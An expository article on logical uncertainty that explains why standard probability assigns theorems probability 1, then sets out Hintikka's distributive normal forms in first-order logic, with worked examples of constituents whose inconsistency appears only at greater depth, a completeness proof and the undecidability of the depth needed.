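# Assigning Probabilities to Logical Sentences by Depth When Inconsistency May Appear Only Later

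## Uncertainty about what follows from what

The 10^100th decimal digit of pi is either odd or even, and arithmetic determines which. But nobody has the computing power to work it out, so a person who had to bet on it could reasonably give "odd" a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of one half. This is an example of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already accepts, rather than about empirical facts such as tomorrow's weather. Contributors to the discussion forum LessWrong use this example in their entry on logical uncertainty, and describe making formal sense of that one half as the field's main goal.

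Mathematicians hold graded opinions like this all the time. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) gives about one tenth to each possible value of the googolth digit of pi, even though nobody has proved that pi's digits occur equally often. For a very large number N that is untested for divisors, he suggests a credence of about 1/ln N that N is prime, because the prime number theorem implies that about that fraction of the numbers near N are prime. For a number near 10^100, this is roughly 1 in 230.

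These opinions also respond to evidence, which can itself be mathematical. The philosopher David Corfield, replying to Yuan, gave the example of someone who has derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its top cut off and is 50% confident in it. A friend then reports that when the height is set to zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. A correct formula would be sure to pass this check. If the person had put the chance that the formula is wrong but passes anyway at 0.1, the prior chance of passing was 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and by Bayes' theorem their new credence in the formula is 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. The person already knew the area of a ring, so they learned only a consequence of their own formula, which they could have worked out themselves.

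### Why standard probability leaves no room for it

The calculation looks like ordinary probability, but the ordinary axioms rule out the numbers it starts from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* lists the axioms in the form that applies to sentences:

1. P(A) ≥ 0 for every sentence A.
2. If T is a logical truth, P(T) = 1.
3. If A and B are logically incompatible, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

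Logically equivalent sentences therefore have equal probability. Let A and B be equivalent. Then A is incompatible with not-B, and "A or not-B" is a logical truth, so P(A) + P(not-B) = 1. Likewise, P(B) + P(not-B) = 1, so P(A) = P(B). Yuan takes this equality as an axiom, alongside probability 1 for a trivial truth and the rule P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not-B), and calls an assignment that meets all these conditions *coherent*. Since all logical truths are equivalent, a theorem gets probability 1, just as "A or not-A" does, however long its shortest proof is.

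The digit of pi needs one more step, because its parity follows from the axioms of arithmetic, not from pure logic alone. If A implies B, then B is equivalent to "A, or else B without A", so P(B) cannot be smaller than P(A). Calculating the digit would take finitely many steps and use finitely many axioms, so anyone certain of those axioms must be certain of the result. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, illustrate this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. On this theory, the credence in "odd" must be 1 or 0, so both a credence of one half and the 50% confidence in the cone formula are mistakes.

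Logical omniscience is the idealising assumption that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. One defence of it is based on betting. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued for the probability axioms by showing that a reasoner who violates them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the objection that the bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that the customer does not. For example, someone who pays 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if a remote digit of pi is odd has bought a guaranteed loss if the digit is even. The betting defence therefore shows that ignorance of logic can cost money, but it doesn't help someone who is ignorant and has to name a price anyway. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory, complained that it would require a bettor to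 compute a remote digit of pi however much thinking that took, and the philosopher Ian Hacking replied that the difficulty was entirely general.

Allowing a credence of one half while leaving everything else in place does not work either, as an argument in the LessWrong entry shows. One of the two parities is false, but the bettor still gives it credence 0.5. Anything follows from a false statement of arithmetic, including that the bettor wins a billion dollars, so the bet would be worth at least half a billion. It follows equally well that the bettor loses a billion, so the calculation cannot be trusted. A reasoner who gives an impossibility positive credence evidently cannot also draw all of its consequences.

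A more careful repair keeps the rule that P(A) ≤ P(B) when A implies B, but applies it only once the reasoner has proved the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what the credences should be before the proof is found. Their own proposal, logical induction, treats credences as market prices. Huang (2019), in *On Learning to Prove*, looks for credences that could guide a search for proofs. The standard conditions are circular for that purpose, because giving equivalent sentences equal probability requires knowing which sentences are equivalent, and that is what the credences were supposed to help the prover find out.

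### First-order logic in brief

Stating exactly what a reasoner can and cannot find out requires a specific logic. The usual choice is first-order logic, a formal language for describing individuals and their relations. Huang notes that it can in principle encode most of modern mathematics when the axioms of set theory are added.

A *predicate* stands for a property or a relation. "Is prime" applies to one individual, and "is less than", written <, applies to two. Variables such as x and y range over individuals. The connectives ¬, ∧, ∨ and → stand for "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". There are two *quantifiers*: ∃x means "there is an x such that" and ∀x means "for every x". The expression y < x is neither true nor false by itself because x and y are unspecified. An expression becomes a *sentence* once quantifiers govern all its variables.

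The *quantifier depth* of a sentence, "depth" for short, is the largest number of quantifiers nested inside one another. This sentence has depth 1:

∃x (x < x), "something is less than itself".

This one, which is also Huang's example, has depth 2:

∀x ∃y (y < x), "for everything there is something less than it".

Depth measures only how deeply quantifiers are nested. The sentence ∃x (x < x) ∧ ∃y ¬(y < y) contains two quantifiers, but its depth is 1 because neither lies inside the other.

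Whether a sentence is true depends on an *interpretation*, which consists of a domain of individuals and a specification of which predicates hold of which individuals. Most textbooks require at least one individual in the domain, though Huang allows none. An interpretation that makes a sentence true is a *model* of it. The integers in their usual order are a model of the depth-2 sentence, but the natural numbers are not, because none of them is less than 0. Logic alone does not require the symbol < to mean the usual order. If it is interpreted as "is no greater than", the depth-1 sentence is true of the integers too.

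The remaining definitions follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000). A sentence is *valid* if it is true in every interpretation, and *satisfiable* if it is true in at least one. *Consistency* is defined by proof rather than by interpretations. A sentence is consistent if the rules of proof cannot derive both some sentence and its negation from it. An inconsistent sentence may look consistent at first. For example, "some individual is less than exactly those individuals that are not less than themselves" seems fine until one asks whether that individual is less than itself, and finds that it is if and only if it is not.

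Coherent credences can also be described in terms of models. Yuan states a theorem, which he believes is due to the logician Haim Gaifman, about assignments that give probability 1 to every sentence of some theory T. Such an assignment is coherent exactly when there is a probability distribution over the models of T under which P(A) is the chance that A is true in a randomly drawn model. Coherent uncertainty is therefore uncertainty about which model one is in. For example, Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers, has many different models. A reasoner who accepts the axioms and later comes to believe that they are consistent can withdraw its credence from the models where the statement of their consistency is false. But the googolth digit of pi has the same parity in every model, so no distribution over models gives probability one half to its being even,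 and no shift of credence between models can represent someone changing their mind about it after another hour of calculation.

### Searching for a contradiction

Two theorems connect proofs with models. Soundness means that every provable sentence is valid. The completeness theorem, which Kurt Gödel published in 1930, is the converse. Every valid sentence has a proof, and every consistent sentence has a model. A sentence is therefore consistent exactly when it is satisfiable, even though consistency is defined in terms of finite strings of symbols and satisfiability in terms of domains that may be infinite.

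Every proof is finite and can be checked mechanically, so a machine can run through all possible proofs in some fixed order. If a sentence is inconsistent, completeness guarantees that some proof derives a contradiction from it, and the machine will eventually reach that proof. If the sentence is consistent, the search never ends, so it cannot establish that no contradiction exists.

David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the *Entscheidungsproblem*, the decision problem of finding a mechanical procedure that determines whether any given sentence is provable. Church had already proved that the problem has no solution in certain systems containing arithmetic, and in *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem* (Church 1936) he extended this result to first-order logic. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, reached the same conclusion using his abstract computing machines. For each machine he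 constructed a first-order sentence whose predicates describe the machine's run: which symbol is on which square of the tape at each moment, which square the machine is reading, its internal state, and which moment comes next. In effect, the sentence means that if a run starts from a blank tape and follows the machine's instructions, a 0 appears at some point. Turing proved that the sentence is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0 at some point. A procedure for deciding provability would therefore also decide whether any given machine ever prints a 0, and he had shown earlier in the paper that no procedure can do this.

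Limiting the depth of sentences does not solve the problem by itself. Turing showed that his sentences can all be put in a form with nine quantifiers at the front, or eight after minor changes. The vocabulary still grows from machine to machine, since each symbol and each internal state needs its own predicate.

A sentence is inconsistent exactly when its negation is provable, so the result also means that no algorithm can sort all sentences into the consistent and the inconsistent. By completeness, a systematic search for proofs eventually finds every inconsistency, but consistency can be established only in some cases, such as when someone exhibits a model. For example, ∀x ∃y (y < x) is true in a domain with a single individual that is less than itself. If we add that nothing is less than itself and that < is transitive, the sentence is still consistent, because the integers are a model.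 But every model is now infinite, so a machine that tries finite domains one after another will never find one.

No collection of such methods can cover every case. If a second search eventually certified every consistent sentence, we could alternate it with the search for contradictions, and one of the two would always finish. Together they would decide whether any given sentence is consistent, which Church and Turing proved no algorithm can do. For the same reason, no algorithm can calculate from the sentence alone how many steps the search might need to find a contradiction. If one could, a search of that length that found none would prove consistency.

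The digit of pi is an easier case than the consistency of an arbitrary sentence, because the bettor can compute it with a known procedure that is certain to stop. A reasoner who has searched a long time for a contradiction in such a sentence and found none does not know whether the search will end soon or go on forever.

A reasoner partway through its analysis has divided the ways things might be into finitely many mutually exclusive possibilities and ruled out those in which it found a contradiction. Some of the rest may also be inconsistent, in ways that only a finer analysis would expose. Full coherence would require the reasoner to give all of these probability 0 now, but no general method can identify them. Yet it may have to bet, or choose which conjecture to work on next, so it needs a way to assign credences at a finite stage of analysis, when it cannot know whether a later stage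 will reveal an inconsistency.

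## Possibilities of a given quantifier depth

In propositional logic, which has connectives but no quantifiers, the division into possibilities is easy to write down. With two basic sentences p and q there are four combinations: p ∧ q, p ∧ ¬q, ¬p ∧ q and ¬p ∧ ¬q. Exactly one of them is true, whatever the facts are, and every sentence built from p and q is equivalent to a disjunction of some of them. For example, p → q is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is equivalent to

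(p ∧ q) ∨ (¬p ∧ q) ∨ (¬p ∧ ¬q).

The *disjunctive normal form* of a propositional sentence lists the combinations of truth values for the basic sentences that make it true. With n basic sentences there are 2^n combinations, all of them consistent because the truth of one basic sentence never constrains the truth of another. A sentence is valid exactly when its normal form contains every combination, so anyone with enough time can settle a question of propositional logic by writing out a finite list.

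As Huang explains, the obvious way to extend this to first-order logic is to name every individual and then eliminate the quantifiers. "For every x" becomes a conjunction with one clause per individual, and "there is an x" becomes a disjunction. This does not work for an infinite domain, because both would be infinitely long and a sentence must be finite. Rudolf Carnap's *state-descriptions*, which record every basic fact about every named individual, have the same problem. Even when the domain is finite, someone who does not know how many individuals it contains cannot list them all.

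The philosopher and logician Jaakko Hintikka avoided the problem by listing kinds of individuals instead of individuals. For a finite vocabulary and a fixed depth, there are only finitely many kinds, however large the domain is. A possibility is a complete statement of which kinds exist. Hintikka introduced the construction in his doctoral thesis, *Distributive Normal Forms in the Calculus of Predicates* (1953). Huang follows the definitions in a later paper, *Distributive Normal Forms in First-Order Logic* (1965), published in the proceedings of the July 1963 Logic Colloquium in Oxford. In his 1973 book *Logic, Language-Games and Information*, Hintikka applied the construction to philosophical questions, such as whether a deduction can convey new information.

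### One predicate and two kinds of individual

The simplest case is a language whose only predicate is monadic, which means that it applies to one individual at a time. Call it P. There are two kinds of individual, those that are P and those that are not. Each kind either exists or does not, which gives four possibilities:

| Name | Sentence | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | ∃x Px ∧ ∃x ¬Px | Some things are P and some are not |
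| All P | ∃x Px ∧ ¬∃x ¬Px | There are things, and all of them are P |
| No P | ¬∃x Px ∧ ∃x ¬Px | There are things, and none of them is P |
| Empty | ¬∃x Px ∧ ¬∃x ¬Px | There is nothing at all |

These four sentences are the *constituents* of depth 1 for this vocabulary. Without the empty domain there are only three.

Every sentence in this language is equivalent to a disjunction of constituents. For example, ∃x Px amounts to "Mixed or All P", and ∀x Px amounts to "All P or Empty". We can read implications off these disjunctions. ∀x Px does not imply ∃x Px here, because Empty is in the disjunction for ∀x Px but not in the one for ∃x Px. The implication holds if we exclude the empty domain.

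With n monadic predicates there are 2^n kinds of individual and therefore 2^(2^n) constituents, so two predicates give 16 and three give 256. Hintikka (1970) points out in *Surface Information and Depth Information* that every one of these is consistent. A domain with one individual of each kind that the constituent lists as existing is a model of it. Depth 1 is enough, because one can always rewrite a monadic sentence so that no quantifier lies inside another. Monadic logic therefore behaves much like propositional logic, and a finite list again settles every question of validity.

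### Describing individuals by their relations

A relation such as < makes the kinds more complicated, because fully describing an individual x requires specifying which other individuals there are and how they are related to x. Fully describing those individuals would involve still others, and the process would never end. Hintikka stopped it by setting a limit, called the depth, on how many individuals a description may introduce one after another.

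He calls a description of a kind of individual an *attributive constituent*. It describes one individual relative to those already mentioned. In the definition below, x_k is the individual being described, x_1, …, x_(k−1) are those already mentioned, and ± before a formula means that the formula appears either as it stands or negated.

- **Depth 0.** Take all the atomic formulas (a predicate applied to variables) that use only x_1, …, x_k and contain x_k. An attributive constituent of depth 0 is a conjunction that contains each of these formulas or its negation.
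- **Depth d, for d greater than 0.** Let A_1, …, A_n be all the attributive constituents of depth d−1 that describe a further individual y relative to x_1, …, x_k. An attributive constituent of depth d is an attributive constituent of depth 0 for x_k, together with ±∃y A_1 ∧ … ∧ ±∃y A_n.

A constituent of depth d is then a statement of which kinds of individual exist when no individual has yet been mentioned. If K_1, …, K_n are all the attributive constituents of depth d−1 for a single variable x, a constituent of depth d has the form

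±∃x K_1(x) ∧ … ∧ ±∃x K_n(x).

Formulas with free variables, such as y < x, have constituents too. These must also specify how the free variables are related. Sentences have no free variables, so their constituents omit this part. By convention, the only constituent at depth 0 is a sentence that is always true.

The definition assumes a finite number of predicates and no names or function symbols. This loses little generality, since any one sentence contains only finitely many predicates. Huang replaces a name c with the predicate "is c" and an axiom that something satisfies it, and he notes that relations can replace functions if the language has equality.

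Huang also gives an equivalent form that is easier to read. It lists the kinds that exist and adds that every individual belongs to one of them, instead of separately denying that each other kind exists. A constituent is therefore fixed by a set of kinds, and each kind is fixed by a depth-0 description and a set of simpler kinds. Scott (1979), in *A note on distributive normal forms*, used this structure to redefine constituents as sets of finite rank (sets built up in finitely many stages), so that one can study them without reference to a formal language.

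If < is the only predicate, there are two kinds of individual at depth 1, those that are less than themselves and those that are not, so there are four constituents. These are the four in the table with "x < x" in place of "Px". None of them describes how two different individuals are related. At depth 2, the description of x also covers how a second individual y may stand to it. Each of the atomic formulas x < y, y < x and y < y can be true or false, so y can stand to x in eight ways. A kind of individual at this depth is specified by whether x < x and which of the eight ways occur.

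The integers in their usual order are an example. No integer is less than itself. For any integer x, some integers are above x and some are below it. x itself is neither, and it counts as a possible y because there is no symbol for equality to rule it out. So the same three of the eight ways occur for every integer, and the depth-2 constituent that is true of the integers lists exactly one kind as existing. The constituent for the natural numbers lists two kinds, because 0 has nothing below it while every other number has numbers both above and below it.

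Languages with equality use an "exclusive" reading of the quantifiers, so that "there is a y" means "there is a y other than the individuals already mentioned". *Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (Huang, 2020) defines constituents this way. The integer x then no longer counts as one of its own companions, so only "above" and "below" occur.

### Constituents and comparison games

The rational numbers in their usual order satisfy the same depth-2 constituent as the integers, because every rational also has others above and below it. But between any two rationals there is a third, which is not true of the integers. Stating this requires three nested quantifiers:

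∀x ∀y (x < y → ∃z (x < z ∧ z < y)).

The two number systems therefore satisfy different constituents of depth 3.

Another way to make such comparisons is a game, associated with the logicians Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Roland Fraïssé, that two players play over a fixed number of rounds. In each round, a challenger picks an individual from either of two interpretations, and a responder picks one from the other. The responder wins if, at the end, the individuals picked from one interpretation stand in the same relations to one another as their counterparts in the other. If the interpretations are the integers and the rationals, the responder can always win a two-round game. In a three-round game, the challenger can win by picking the integers 0 and 1, then a rational between the responder's two replies, because no integer lies between 0 and 1.

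The responder can be sure of winning the d-round game exactly when the two interpretations satisfy the same constituent of depth d. If they do, the same kinds of individual exist on both sides, so the responder can answer the challenger's first pick with an individual of the same kind. Individuals of the same kind have the same kinds of companion, so the responder can match the next pick too, and each round uses up one level of the description. Huang puts the connection in terms of model theory, where the consistent constituents of a given depth correspond to what are called isomorphism types of that depth. Väänänen, in *On the semantics of informational independence*, worked in the opposite direction, using an Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé game to define a distributive normal form for independence-friendly logic, an extension of first-order logic due to Hintikka and Gabriel Sandu.

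The game compares interpretations that exist, so it corresponds only to the consistent constituents. The recursive definition also generates conjunctions that no interpretation satisfies. This helps a reasoner who has not yet found the inconsistencies, because the definition lists every possibility without requiring the reasoner to know which ones are consistent.

### How many possibilities there are

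The list is finite, but very long. Huang states the recursion for its length. Let N(d, k) be the number of attributive constituents of depth d that describe an individual x_k relative to k−1 others. For a single two-place predicate, 2k−1 atomic formulas contain x_k: one relates x_k to itself, and two relate it to each of the others. This gives:

- N(0, k) = 2^(2k−1)
- N(d, k) = N(0, k) × 2^N(d−1, k+1)
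- the number of constituents of depth d = 2^N(d−1, 1)

At depth 2, N(0, 2) = 2^3 = 8, so there are N(1, 1) = 2 × 2^8 = 512 kinds of individual. At depth 3, N(0, 3) = 2^5 = 32, so N(1, 2) = 8 × 2^32 = 2^35, and N(2, 1) = 2 × 2^(2^35) = 2^(2^35+1).

| Depth of constituent | Kinds of individual | Constituents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 512 | 2^512 |
| 3 | 2^(2^35+1) | 2^(2^(2^35+1)) |

The number of constituents at depth 2 has 155 digits. At depth 3, the number of kinds of individual alone has about ten billion digits, and each kind may or may not exist. A larger vocabulary also increases these numbers sharply. With two two-place predicates instead of one, there are 2^66 kinds of individual and 2^(2^66) constituents at depth 2.

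In *Minimizing Disjunctive Normal Forms of Pure First-Order Logic*, Lampert (2017) calls Hintikka's forms "enormously complex" and offers an algorithm for shorter ones. For Huang, the forms' size rules out direct implementation but doesn't affect the theory, which needs only a finite list at each depth.

Each additional level of depth adds an exponential, so it matters how depth is measured. Counting every nested quantifier can overstate it. In ∃x (Px ∧ ∃y Qy) one quantifier lies inside the other, but the sentence is equivalent to ∃x Px ∧ ∃y Qy, which has depth 1. Hintikka suggested counting nested quantifiers only when they are *connected*. Two quantifiers are connected if their variables occur together in an atomic formula, or if a chain of intermediate variables links them, each occurring in an atomic formula with the next. Under this definition, the original sentence also has depth 1.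 Hintikka added that the change did not affect the rest of his argument, and the simpler count is sufficient here too.

### Distributive normal forms

A *distributive normal form* is a disjunction of constituents of the same depth. Converting a sentence into one is a mechanical process, which the earlier example ∀x ∃y (y < x) can illustrate. First rewrite it without the universal quantifier:

¬∃x ¬∃y (y < x).

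The innermost formula, ∃y (y < x), describes a single individual x. Of the eight ways that y can stand to x, four include y < x, and the formula is true of x when x's description lists at least one of those four as occurring. Of the 512 kinds of individual, 2 × 2^4 = 32 list none of the four, so the formula is equivalent to the disjunction of the other 480 kinds, and its negation to the disjunction of the 32. Putting ∃x in front of the negation gives "there is an individual of at least one of these 32 kinds", which is true in every constituent that lists at least one of the 32 as existing. The outermost negation then leaves the constituents that list none of the 32 as existing. Each of the remaining 480 kinds can still exist or not, so the normal form is a disjunction of 2^480 constituents, about one in every four billion constituents of depth 2.

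The same rules work for any sentence. Negation replaces a set of constituents with all the other constituents of that depth, and "or" merges two sets. An existential quantifier distributes over "or", because "there is something of kind K or kind L" is equivalent to "there is a K or there is an L".

Huang summarises the theory in three properties, all of which come from Hintikka:

1. **Existence.** Every sentence of depth d is equivalent to a disjunction of constituents of depth d.
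2. **Mutual exclusion.** No two different constituents of the same depth can both be true.
3. **Expansion.** Every constituent is equivalent to a disjunction of constituents of any given greater depth, called its refinements.

The conversion procedure establishes existence. Any two different constituents are mutually exclusive because at least one kind exists under one of them but not under the other. In any interpretation, each kind either exists or does not, so at least one constituent is true. Exactly one constituent of each depth is therefore true, as with the rows of a truth table. It also follows that only finitely many of the infinitely many sentences of each depth differ in meaning. With < as the only predicate, every sentence of depth 1 is equivalent to one of at most 16 sentences, one for each set of the four constituents.

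Expansion relates constituents of depth d to constituents of depth d+1. Deleting the innermost layer of quantifiers from a constituent of depth d+1, along with everything they govern, and merging any descriptions that have become identical gives a constituent of depth d. The original is one of its refinements. For example, the depth-1 constituent for < "there are things, and none is less than itself" has as its refinements the depth-2 constituents that list at least one kind of thing and only kinds with ¬(x < x). There are 256 such kinds, so it has 2^256 − 1 refinements.

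Depth 1 is enough for a single monadic predicate P, but applying the general recursion to depth 2 gives an expansion small enough to show in full. At depth 2, a kind specifies whether x is P, whether some y is P, and whether some y is not P. This gives 2 × 2^2 = 8 kinds and 2^8 = 256 constituents. In four of the 8 kinds x is P, so All P has 2^4 − 1 = 15 refinements, one for each nonempty subset of those four. No P also has 15, Mixed has 15 × 15 = 225, and Empty has 1, for a total of 256.

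Only one of the 15 refinements of All P is consistent. Each of the others lists at least one kind of individual that could not exist in a world where everything is P. One such kind is an x that is P when no y is P, which is impossible because x itself would be such a y. Mixed, No P and Empty also have one consistent refinement each, so 252 of the 256 constituents are inconsistent. On the exclusive reading of the quantifiers, 9 are consistent, because depth 2 can then distinguish between no individuals of a given kind, exactly one, and at least two.

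Unlike in propositional logic, a sentence can have several normal forms of the same depth, because adding an inconsistent constituent as a disjunct does not change when the sentence is true. These normal forms must share the same consistent constituents but may differ in the inconsistent ones. For the same reason, an inconsistent constituent could refine two different parents if an expansion only had to be equivalent to the constituent it expands. In his first paper, Huang handled this by keeping only one of the parents. In *Elementary Logic in Linear Space*, he finds each constituent's parent by removing the deepest layer of quantifiers, as above. Either way, the constituents form a tree, with the single constituent of depth 0 at the root and each constituent's refinements as its children.

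A sentence is valid exactly when its normal form contains every consistent constituent of its depth. If a mechanical definition produced only consistent constituents and kept the three properties mechanical, we could decide whether any sentence is valid by converting it to normal form and checking that no constituent is missing. Church and Turing proved that no mechanical procedure can decide this. Nelte (1997), in *Formulas of first-order logic in distributive normal form*, attributes the main differences between Hintikka's forms and the propositional ones to the fact that no definition of the constituents makes all of them consistent. A fixed mechanical test finds some of the inconsistent constituents. Converting the sentence is also mechanical, so the only difficulty in deciding validity is finding the others.

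## Inconsistencies that only deeper expansion reveals

A constituent lists the kinds of individuals that exist, and each kind has its own list of companions. All these lists describe the same domain, so they can contradict one another. Suppose a depth-2 constituent for < lists two kinds. An individual of the first kind is not less than itself, and none of its companions is less than itself either. An individual of the second kind is less than itself. The quantifiers range over everything, so if an individual of the first kind exists, nothing is less than itself, and no individual of the second kind can exist.

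A kind can also be impossible on its own. In a language without equality, an individual counts as one of its own companions. If x is not less than itself, its companions must include a y with ¬(x < y), ¬(y < x) and ¬(y < y), because x is such a y. If x is less than itself, they must include a y with x < y, y < x and y < y. Half of the 512 kinds at this depth lack the required companion. A consistent constituent can list only the other 256, so at most 2^256 of the 2^512 constituents of depth 2 are consistent.

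### A mechanical test

A computer can look for both kinds of clash by comparing the parts of a constituent with one another. A constituent is *trivially inconsistent* if it fails a fixed test of this kind before any expansion. Logicians have proposed several such tests, and the one below is strong enough for everything that follows.

It treats a single constituent of depth d as a tree with d levels. (This is a tree inside one constituent, separate from the tree that connects constituents to their refinements.) The top level has a node for each kind that the constituent lists as existing, and each of these nodes contains the depth-0 description of an individual x_1. Below a node that describes x_k are its children, one for each kind of further individual x_(k+1) that exists relative to x_1, …, x_k. The test has two conditions, which apply to every node above the bottom level:

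1. *Reappearance.* Let the node describe x_k, and let x_i be any of x_1, …, x_k. At least one child must be able to stand for x_i over again. To check a child, substitute x_i for x_(k+1) everywhere in the part of the tree that starts from it. The child qualifies if no path from the top of the tree down through it now both affirms and denies the same atomic formula.
2. *Agreement.* Take the parts of the tree that start from the node's children. Delete every atomic formula that mentions x_k, rename x_(k+1) as x_k, x_(k+2) as x_(k+1) and so on, and merge any duplicates. The result must be identical to the parts of the tree that start from the node and its siblings, with their bottom level removed.

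A constituent that violates either condition is trivially inconsistent. Reappearance is necessary for consistency because x_(k+1) ranges over the whole domain, which includes the individuals already described. Agreement is necessary because mentioning x_k does not change what else exists, so the lists of individuals drawn up before and after mentioning x_k must match, apart from the information about x_k. Hintikka stated the second condition in terms of quantifiers. Deleting a layer of quantifiers from a constituent, or from any attributive constituent inside it, must give the same result whichever layer one deletes.

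The impossible kind described earlier violates reappearance, and the incompatible pair violates agreement. Languages with equality need a modified test, because under the exclusive reading an individual does not reappear among its own companions.

### A constituent that passes at depth 2 and fails at depth 3

About 2^240 of the depth-2 constituents for < pass the test. Some of these are still inconsistent, which is easiest to see among the refinements of the depth-1 constituent "there are things, and none is less than itself". It has 2^256 − 1 refinements at depth 2, but only 255 pass. In these, no companion y of x is less than itself, so y can stand to x in four ways:

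- unrelated to x
- above x (x < y but not y < x)
- below x (y < x but not x < y)
- mutually related to x (x < y and y < x)

The individual x is itself an unrelated companion, so every kind includes an unrelated companion. The kinds differ only in which of the other three ways occur, so there are 2^3 = 8 kinds and 2^8 − 1 = 255 nonempty lists of kinds.

Of these 255 constituents, 231 are consistent and 24 are not. If y is above x, then x is below y, so a domain in which some individual has something above it must also contain an individual that has something below it, and vice versa. Twelve of the inconsistent constituents list a kind with something above it but no kind with something below it, and the other twelve do the reverse. Each of the 231 consistent constituents has a model, which we can construct by taking infinitely many individuals of each listed kind and linking each one to new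 partners as its kind requires.

The simplest of the 24, C, lists only one kind of individual. An individual x of this kind is not less than itself, has something above it, has nothing below it and has no mutually related companion. C is therefore true only if everything has something above it but nothing has anything below it. A person sees the contradiction immediately, but C passes the test at depth 2. Reappearance holds because x is among its own unrelated companions. Deleting every mention of x from the list of its companions leaves only "an individual that is not less than itself", which matches C's top-level list. The description of x includes a y above it, but at this depth it does not cover y's own companions.

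At depth 3, the description also covers a third individual z and how it is related to x and y. Take any refinement of C at this depth:

1. Since it refines C, it lists a y above x.
2. By reappearance, one of the possible z's below the node for y must be able to stand for x. Because x < y and not y < x, this z satisfies z < y and not y < z.
3. Now delete all mention of x. What remains of the description of y is an individual that has something below it.
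4. By agreement, this must be one of the kinds that C lists. But the only kind in C has nothing below it.

So no refinement can satisfy both conditions, which means that all 2^M − 1 refinements of C at depth 3, where M = (2^(2^32) − 1)^2, are trivially inconsistent. The same argument works for the other 23 constituents, with "above" and "below" exchanged where necessary. Huang describes going one level deeper as constructing an additional object, whose presence can change whether the original possibility looks consistent. Here the additional object is x itself, described again from the position of y.

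If we added a rule that compares "above" with "below" directly, the test would reject all 24 at depth 2. We can add any mechanical check that rejects only inconsistent constituents, but no such check rejects all of them, because validity is undecidable.

### Every inconsistency appears at some depth

A constituent is inconsistent exactly when, at some depth, all its refinements are trivially inconsistent. The example is an instance of this general result, which Huang calls completeness and attributes to Hintikka.

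If all of a constituent's refinements at some greater depth are trivially inconsistent, then the constituent is inconsistent too, because it is equivalent to the disjunction of those refinements.

For the other direction, suppose that a constituent C has at least one refinement that passes the test at every depth. We can show that C is consistent by constructing a model.

**Finding an infinite path.** Removing the deepest layer from a constituent that passes the test leaves one that also passes, so the refinements of C that pass form a tree with C at the root. The tree is infinite, but each node has only finitely many children, so by Kőnig's lemma it contains an infinite path. The path can be built starting from the root, which has infinitely many nodes below it. Any node with infinitely many nodes below it has a child with the same property, because finitely many children with finitely many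 nodes below each would make only finitely many nodes altogether. Always moving to such a child gives an infinite sequence of constituents C, C′, C″, … that all pass the test, each refining the previous one by one level.

If C lists no kinds, the empty domain is a model. Otherwise, we choose individuals one at a time, starting with an individual a_1 of a kind that C lists and then a companion a_2 from the description of a_1. Each choice uses up one level of the description, but moving to the next constituent on the path adds a level, so the description never runs out of levels. Every description also lists companions that must exist, and we must eventually add them all. Agreement guarantees that when we add a new individual, each companion still missing for an earlier one has a counterpart in the new description. At each stage we add a companion that has been missing longest. Only finitely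 many new companions are required at any stage, so we add each one after finitely many steps.

The domain consists of the chosen individuals, related as their descriptions specify. Every kind that C lists exists, because we have supplied every companion that the descriptions require. No other kind exists, because reappearance and agreement ensure that each chosen individual fits one of the listed kinds relative to any of the others. C is true in this domain, so it is consistent.

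The theorem also provides a method of proof. We can prove a sentence by converting its negation into distributive normal form, discarding the trivially inconsistent constituents, expanding the rest by one level, and repeating the last two steps until no constituents remain. If the sentence is valid, this eventually happens. Every valid sentence therefore has such a proof, which gives another route to Gödel's completeness theorem.

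### Which tests are strong enough

The proof depends on the details of the test. Huang, crediting Nelte, notes that some versions of trivial inconsistency are too weak to guarantee completeness. For the test that Hintikka published in 1965, the known difficulty is an error in his proof of completeness, which does not show that the result is false.

Hintikka's test has the same agreement condition but a weaker form of reappearance. When it checks whether a child can stand for x_i, it compares the child only with the node directly above, not with the whole path from the top. An attributive constituent records only the relations that involve the latest individual, so the node for x_3, for example, doesn't specify how x_1 and x_2 are related. That information is in the node for x_2. A child of the x_3 node could therefore pass as a second copy of x_1 while describing the relation between x_1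 and x_2 wrongly.

The error in the proof comes from the same feature. Hintikka assumed that substituting x_i for the new individual would turn the child's description back into its parent's. This is true only when x_i is the latest individual, x_k. For an earlier individual, the substitution gives the relations involving x_i, whereas the parent's description gives those involving x_k.

Some depth-2 attributive constituents pass Hintikka's test but fail the stronger one. His test may still be complete, because it might reject all their refinements at a greater depth. A counterexample would have to be an endless sequence of constituents, each refining the last, that all pass Hintikka's test but some of which fail the stronger one. In 1997 it was still open whether such a sequence exists. Comparing a child with the whole path is a natural condition that is sufficient for the proof, although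 Hintikka had thought natural conditions could not be much stronger than his.

### Why no algorithm can say how deep to go

Completeness guarantees that expansion will expose an inconsistent constituent eventually. Huang notes that the required depth is not computable. The argument for the stronger claim that it has no computable bound resembles the earlier one about the length of a search for proofs:

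1. Given a constituent and a depth e, an algorithm can list all its refinements at depth e and test each of them. The list is finite and the test is mechanical.
2. If a constituent is inconsistent, there is some depth at which all its refinements fail the test. They also all fail at every greater depth, because a deeper refinement that passed would have an ancestor that passed.
3. Suppose, for contradiction, that an algorithm could calculate from any constituent C a number b(C) with this property: if C is inconsistent, all its refinements fail the test at depth b(C).
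4. We could then decide whether C is consistent. Calculate b(C), expand C to that depth and test the refinements. If they all fail, C is inconsistent. If any passes, C is consistent.
5. We could then also decide whether any sentence is valid, by converting its negation into normal form and checking each constituent. Church and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

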